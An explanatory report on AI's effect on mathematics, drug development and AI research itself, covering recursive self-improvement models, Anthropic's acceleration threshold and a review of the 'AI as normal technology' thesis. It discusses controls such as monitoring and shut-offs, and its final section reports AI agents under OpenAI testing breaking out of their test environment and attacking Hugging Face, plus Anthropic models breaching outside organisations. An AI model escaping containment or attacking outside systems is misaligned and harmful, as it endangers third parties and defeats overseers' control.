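A Lean check also doesn't confirm that the code matches the written proof. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's code did not match its written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

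The agents built on earlier work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the solution follows a strategy closely related to one proposed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They launched it after hearing rumours of a rival result, shifted agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, and OpenAI denied seeing any of their work before its release.

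The speed came from a large amount of labour. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at an assumed price of $50 per million. That is well above the prize, and it excludes OpenAI's work on other problems. NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Solves 90-Year-Old Maths Problem In 88 Hours* reports that an OpenAI researcher called the process "very expensive" but expected costs to fall.

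Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most complete result. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he has not yet mastered. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The 250,000-page figure in many news reports comes from a joke for which he apologised, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so outsiders confirmed that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said in December that the institute had not decided whether its prize could go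 to a proof made this way, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of less famous results from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

### What a proof is worth before anyone understands it

Computers had already produced proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to work through nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and some mathematicians objected. But Appel and Haken devised the argument themselves and used the computer for the routine part, whereas the AI devised part of the argument in the Riemann proof.

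Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, argued in September that solving problems is only a "proxy" for understanding, which takes time and human contact. Their letter, described in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, appeared before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof illustrates their concern. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and computers had confirmed it for trillions of cases. The proof secures the many published theorems that assume the hypothesis. New methods, which usually matter more, will come only when people or AI systems work out why the proof works.

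The Yang–Mills result has a similar limit. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, the AI supplied skilled labour that the field had lacked. Witten guesses that a proof of the mass gap, which has no such groundwork, is still far off.

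Some results could have quicker consequences. In October OpenAI also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers' long-held assumption that there is a limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds, faster methods may exist for tasks in biology and database management, but someone still has to find them.

### Papers, patents and drugs

The broadest evidence for most of science comes from publications. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, examined 41 million natural science papers published since 1980. The researchers trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders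 1.4 years earlier.

Collectively, however, research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones lay close together, then compared equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI. The AI papers covered about 5 percent less of the map, and there was 22 percent less engagement among follow-up papers. AI seems to draw scientists towards established topics with plenty of data.

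Productive researchers and well-funded laboratories probably adopted AI first, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a given scientist. Most of the papers also predate ChatGPT, so they show the effects of older machine learning.

Patents are limited evidence of whether AI is speeding up discovery. Baily and colleagues report that an index of AI-related patents in the United States began climbing in 2018 and settled about 50 percent higher from 2019. But these are patents on AI, which may be unrelated to inventions that AI helped make, and the rise came before ChatGPT. They also count about 60 public companies a quarter since 2023 that have mentioned AI in connection with research, but this only measures what executives talk about.

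Drug approvals are a better test because regulators check the results. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 59 novel drugs in 2018 and 50 in 2024, with no upward trend in between. Carollo and colleagues say AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, but they support this with three examples: AlphaFold, Navier–Stokes and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. They give no measure of the overall effect.

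### Why trials still take years

Approvals could hardly have risen yet, because discovering a molecule takes only a small part of the time needed to develop a drug. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage. The last column shows what would happen if AI made the discovery stage ten times faster and didn't change the others.

| Stage | Typical years | With discovery ten times faster |
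|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials, three phases | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Submission and regulatory review | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | about 9.5 |

Making drug discovery ten times faster would shorten the whole development process by only 30 percent, and even instant discovery would leave nine years. Similarly, programmers with AI tools wrote far more code but released only a little more software. Reviewers can get through code faster by checking less of it, but a trial that measures whether patients are alive after two years takes just as long when a computer designed the molecule.

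AI could help more by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail. In figures from Paul and colleagues, 54 percent of candidates pass the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 34 percent pass the second, which tests whether the drug works. Then 70 percent of the remaining candidates pass the third, and 91 percent of those win approval. Overall, about 12 percent of the candidates that enter trials reach the market.

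Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. If success rates in later phases stayed the same, that would raise the share of candidates approved from 12 to 19 percent, or about 60 percent more drugs. But safer molecules aren't necessarily more effective. Only ten AI-discovered drugs had completed phase 2, where most candidates fail, and four had passed. That is close to the usual rate of about one third, and ten trials are too few to show a difference.

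## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A drug that AI helped to design still needs years of human trials, but AI research has no equivalent delay. A laboratory can test a new training method on a small model within days and use it in the next large model within months, and that model can then help with further research. By December 2026 there was good evidence, most of it from METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was speeding up this work. There was much less evidence that this feedback loop was strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

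### When the loop sustains itself

Many technologies have helped to improve themselves. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made their own fuel cheaper, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. But better computers alone were never enough to sustain Moore's law, which has also required ever more researchers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong a loop has to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips for training. In their model, better algorithms let developers train a more capable AI with the same computing power, and a more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. In simplified notation, the acceleration is self-sustaining if:

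a + b · c > 1

Here c is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, and b is the percentage by which the improvements researchers find each month increase when capability rises 1 percent. The variable a is how much those monthly improvements grow, apart from AI's help, because the algorithms are already 1 percent better.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Once algorithms are 1 percent better, the monthly improvements must also be 1 percent larger to keep the growth rate the same. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, and the shortfall, 1 − a, measures how much harder ideas become to find. The condition is therefore equivalent to b · c > 1 − a, which means each gain in AI must raise research output by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

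Suppose a is 0.5. If b · c is 0.4, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent longer than the one before. If b · c is 0.6, the total is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time. A small difference in the strength of the loop can therefore determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

Automating all AI research would not guarantee acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But if ideas got harder to find faster than the machines improved, each doubling of AI capability could take longer than the last, even without human researchers.

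Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different method. He calculates a ratio, R, by dividing how much a gain in AI raises research productivity by how much the same gain makes the remaining problems harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next.

His model also shows why we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether a loop has crossed the threshold. A laboratory that spends more can progress quickly even with R below 1. If R is above 1, the extra progress can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress would take at least 1.9 years to double, and would look like ordinary growth for some time.

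Sharing between companies can also take the whole industry over the threshold. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but across the two, each unit leads to another 1.1.

### Why automating half the work doesn't double the pace

A laboratory can automate much of its work and progress only a little faster, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, then:

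speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine can speed it up only so far, because some of the work can't be split among them. The same reasoning applies to AI development. If AI does half the work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

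| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few percent. The formula is based on a fixed mix of work, so it understates the speed-up if researchers can usefully do more of whatever now takes little effort, such as running small experiments, but overstates it if the work also has to wait for chips.

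### What the laboratories report

AI companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

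AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the research, however, since researchers also choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if each line of code required a fixed amount of this other work, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If coding had taken half of engineers' time, that limit would be a doubling. An eightfold rise means that engineers now produce far more code for each hour of other work, and some of that code is probably worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

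In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of who leads each part of its AI research and development. Claude's share was under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, an obvious weakness. Even if the index is right, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

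OpenAI said on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI chose the goal and measured the results itself. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more independent system, by March 2028.

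Staff estimates of their own productivity have risen fastest. Anthropic's researchers reported roughly a fourfold gain in April. The Indian Express reports that by autumn, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about 12-fold, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Developers in METR's own trial had misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

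The number of AI agents a laboratory runs at once is a more direct sign that it can copy research labour. The clearest case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, which used around 10,000 copies of one model. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less. It is less clear how much the extra agents contribute, and Naam has argued in a separate post that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

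### How strong the loop was in September

Cunningham and colleagues rewrote their condition using quantities that outsiders can roughly estimate, with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought, a research organisation, built an earlier version of the argument around the same number, which it called r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both efficiency and effort had roughly tripled each year. They estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Research productivity must then rise at least 15 percent for each extra index point.

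Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had almost no effect on researchers' productivity. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain would be ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. They therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

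The shortfall depends heavily on which estimates go into the calculation:

| Changed assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% | No |
| Productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, from a METR survey of technical workers | 2 to 4% | 15% | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, a higher published estimate | 9% | 7% | Yes |

With the lower productivity figures, the loop is 3.5 to 7 times too weak to reach the threshold. This overlaps with Naam's September estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. With the higher efficiency figure, the loop is already above the threshold, unless research effort has also been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. The calculation is a useful guide to what laboratories should measure, but it can't settle whether the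 loop has reached the threshold.

Spending on agents provides a second check. In the same model, one index point is worth running 16 to 35 percent more copies of the AI, and its effect on total research depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI. For that effect to reach 15 percent a point, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, even if a point is worth 35 percent more copies. Laboratories don't publish this share, and the estimate of what a point is worth rests partly on work from 2023.

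### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. The company at first found no sustained doubling. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

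METR's main estimate is that progress at Anthropic had sped up to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. A simple calculation suggests that AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, or about 1.3 times if the 1.4 estimate is right.

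The blogger thezvi writes that METR's researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't reading the data to fit a prior belief. They also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

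On November 10 Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one covers a single model and the other the company's direction. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

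Crossing this line would not make the acceleration self-sustaining, since a laboratory could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace.

Since then Anthropic has also tried to slow the loop down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable. In Burtsev's model, this lengthens τ, the time improvements take to come back as better research, but doesn't change the threshold. If τ is six months, 14 days would lengthen it by about 8 percent. Outsiders can't check whether the company follows the rule.

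### Research that is harder to automate

Evidence from open-ended research is much less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. The study covered only two cases, and laboratories have built stronger models since July. But the results fit the formula, because research still depends on good scientific judgement even when AI does other work quickly.

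Naam reached a similar view from OpenAI's data on its researchers' real tasks. In September he saw no growth in the length of tasks AI could handle, though later figures showed growth. He says little about Anthropic, which has the strongest evidence of acceleration, because it hasn't released comparable data.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of AI research. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI made one step 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed would fall by only 49.5%. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model, where a proper test takes many.

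AI could also speed up its own development without speeding up the economy much, because that only requires it to get better at improving algorithms, not at work like running a hospital.

Computing power could also limit the loop. Gundlach and colleagues have found that algorithms improve faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements work only with more computing power. In an extreme version of this idea, better algorithms would stop raising capability once training compute stopped growing. But developers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they were building ever larger models, and a laboratory short of chips might look for other kinds. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last,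 and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later a model settled a version of a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research is similar because it also has many easy gains for a system that is persistent enough. The main difference is that the proof checker Lean can check a proof for almost nothing, while testing whether a new architecture works at full scale may take an expensive training run.

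### Forecasts of full automation

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint warning about the pace of AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The warning carries weight because independent academics and senior staff at rival companies agreed on it. But the mid-2028 date depends on present trends continuing, and those trends are least certain for open-ended research.

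Individual forecasts have moved earlier. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, a key measure of AI progress that combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's November report, Zvi gave a somewhat less than 50 percent chance that an AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought that many people who had moved their forecasts earlier after the report were only catching up with what the laboratories had already been saying.

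Laboratories could narrow the disagreement by publishing a few numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI. They also ask how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The best test would be to randomly vary the labour and computing power that research teams get, but that would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

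## How well has the "AI as normal technology" thesis held up?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a self-improving AI would take decades to change the economy. Many researchers who expect AI to automate its own development think it will transform everything else soon afterwards. The paper has become the best-known statement of the view that AI will follow past patterns. By December 2026 the evidence supported most of its claims about the economy but gave less support to its claims about keeping AI under control.

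"Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that it doesn't mean mundane or boring. Readers have often taken it that way, and some participants in the forum discussion *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* propose other names.

### The argument of April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to an economic effect into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as language models, companies build products from them, people begin to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to make full use of the products. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, pairs each stage with its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods, experiments with working professionals measure products, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure the last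 stage, so a record benchmark score is evidence only about methods.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work with colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis warning tool from the medical software company Epic illustrates why. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

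In less dangerous work, habits and organisation limit how fast AI is adopted, as they did with electricity in factories, in Paul David's account. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so AI has to learn it on the job, where errors cost money. Self-driving cars improved in this way. As they drove better, companies could test them on harder roads and collect better data, which improved the driving further. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours.

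Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks predict usefulness poorly. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall, which language models are good at. The legal work that would matter most to automate, such as preparing court filings, is the hardest to score because it has no single right answer.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument about safety on a distinction between capability and power. It accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argues that people decide how much access and authority to give it. Companies can audit and monitor a system, give it only the access its task requires, and install automatic shut-offs. The paper also predicts that bad behaviour will surface early. If someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as fast as possible and it broke traffic laws, the result would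 be "immediate shutdown and redesign", long before anyone trusted it with more. The paper argues that markets would also help to discourage unsafe behaviour, citing the self-driving company Cruise, which took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

### What would count against it

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates better AI from social effects, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They call this "almost tautological" for anyone who already thinks that way. They say people shouldn't adopt the thesis because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

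They say the thesis would come under strain if AI agents became capable enough for transformative work in particular fields, and they plan to turn their leaderboard for agents into an early-warning system for this. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that any error would probably undermine the whole thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July keynote, Narayanan repeated this condition, saying the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs.

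Other parts of the thesis would fit almost any outcome. The only rate given for "gradual" is "decades", so slow years confirm it and a fast year can count as early adoption. In July Narayanan said that the last stage, in which organisations adapt, "has not really started yet", even in software engineering. If so, no data collected so far could count against his account of that stage.

The claim that AI won't surpass people who use AI is also hard to test, because every improvement in AI makes its users more capable too. It becomes testable only when restated as a question about what the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription, so if companies lost control of their systems, that could mean the thesis was wrong or that nobody had followed its advice.

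### The record so far

The table covers claims specific enough to have failed by now, or to fail within a few years.

| Claim | Date | Evidence to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not cause a sudden jump in economic output | April 2025 | US output per hour grew 2.1% in a year, about its average since 2019 | Supported |
| Adoption in high-stakes work will be slow | April 2025 | 17% of medical secretaries and assistants use AI; exposure scores predict 61% | Supported |
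| Benchmarks overstate usefulness | April 2025 | Coding tools raised saved changes by 180% but releases by 30% | Supported |
| AI will mostly assist workers, not replace them | April 2025 | Employment is up 4% in the most exposed jobs but has fallen among the youngest workers, for disputed reasons | Supported, except possibly for the young |
| Adoption of generative AI has not been rapid | April 2025 | 43% of workers used it after about three years; 25% used a PC at the same age | Contradicted by numbers of users; undecided by hours of use |
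| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events | April 2025 | Models still trail the best forecasters, by a shrinking margin | Undecided |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | April 2025 | Few tests involve a real sacrifice | Undecided |
| Badly controlled AI will make no business sense, so companies will control it | April 2025 | Agents attacked outside organisations; companies then paused work | Undecided |
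| AI is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement | September 2025 | AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but probably not enough to sustain itself | Undecided, and weaker than in 2025 |
| Risks arise when AI is deployed, not developed | September 2025 | The most serious known incident happened during internal testing | Contradicted |

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the verdict on adoption. They think the number of users is the wrong measure, and fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose reasoning models on a given day almost a year after it first offered them. But they also played down the number of users. Their guide said that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after it reached 100 million users in two months, and that it had only about 200 million a year later. By April 2025, five months before the guide came out, it had 500 million. Their estimate that AI was used in 0.5 to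 3.5 percent of American work hours in 2024 also looks low, since a later survey series already had the share above 4 percent by the third quarter of that year. No comparable record of hours exists for the early PC.

The evidence on high-stakes work is thinner than the verdict suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but mainly for tasks such as transcribing notes. In 2024, about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Both figures predate most of the growth in workplace AI.

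The best new evidence for the thesis concerns reliability. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which would make it far less useful. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency, along with how well agents cope with small changes, whether they know when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. In models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose only 5 to 10 percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, fully automated, and suited to high-stakes work. The team was testing its own thesis, so the results need independent replication.

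Narayanan and Kapoor have become bolder about jobs. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, they argue that writing code was only about a third of the job, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If coding took no time, the same engineers could do at most 1.5 times as much work, which is consistent with the modest rise in releases. They also examined companies that had blamed layoffs on AI and found that financial pressure was the cause.

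But Narayanan also expects AI to take over far more than it does now. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody has yet defined. Employment could then hold up only if that undefined work grew as fast as AI took over the rest.

### The case that AI is abnormal

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He considers recursive self-improvement the central issue and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it. He also rejected the idea that people already forecast about as well as possible, arguing that evolution never selected early humans for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans reached the limit.

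Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. They argue that a team of trained forecasters with simple software can extract nearly everything useful from the available data, and that more computing power adds little. On self-improvement, they replied that the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory. Narayanan argues, for example, that an AI that could redesign itself would still have to wait for clinical trials, and that it could not predict the weather a year ahead, because small errors in the starting measurements grow too fast.

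Chess is an awkward precedent for the "AI as normal technology" thesis. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by the 2010s the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and say that chess is unusual because it rewards speed. Critics point to the prediction of protein shapes, where people were far from the best possible performance and fast reactions didn't matter. The thesis therefore depends on few tasks being like chess or protein prediction, and nobody has shown how many are.

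The thesis's prediction about forecasting should be the first that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI with human forecasters, reported that language models had overtaken the typical member of the public by 2026 but still trailed superforecasters by about 20 percent. It projected that the models would catch up around mid-2027. That would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better, but a clear lead over teams of superforecasters in 2028 would.

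Another objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. A machine that can do most mental work might take 30 years to spread and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan partly agrees, saying that today's models are already capable enough to transform the economy and that the remaining barriers will fall over a couple of decades. On this point the two sides disagree less about what will happen than about whether "normal" describes the technology or its spread.

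The sharpest disagreement is over safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found that the economic data so far fitted the thesis, citing average growth and unemployment below 5 percent, but he worried about what attackers might do with AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before causing harm.

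Narayanan and Kapoor rely on what they call resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover, rather than on restricting the release of AI models. Free software has for years found security flaws faster than any person can, and defenders benefited because they could run it on their own systems first. They think restricting releases would gain only a few months, since freely downloadable models are never far behind the best. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the meantime.

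### How the rival scenario did

*AI 2027*, which came out two weeks before the essay, describes AI systems that take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. It gives dates and numbers, so its authors could compare it with what happened. They put actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at "more like 75%". At 65 percent, the events of the scenario's 33 months would take until mid-2029, and at 75 percent, until the end of 2028. These dates are rough, because the scenario speeds up once AI takes over research, and a weaker feedback loop than it assumes would delay the later events by much more.

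An aggressive scenario that ran a third too fast may still have come closer than the consensus, because most professional forecasts were too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, found that the median expert on its panel had substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor made no forecast of benchmark scores, so none of this counts directly against them. They argue that forecasters rely on benchmark questions because such questions are easy to settle, and that the answers reveal little about the economy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" is settled by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

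The record of *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo has accepted. This suggests that someone can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about their consequences, so *AI 2027*'s 75 percent doesn't carry over to its predictions about governments and the economy.

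Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast can't be given a comparable grade. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. National economic figures will probably match this forecast, but AI developers' behaviour had changed a great deal by late 2026.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Platformer reported that three researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating, and that their 91-page report caused wide alarm. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

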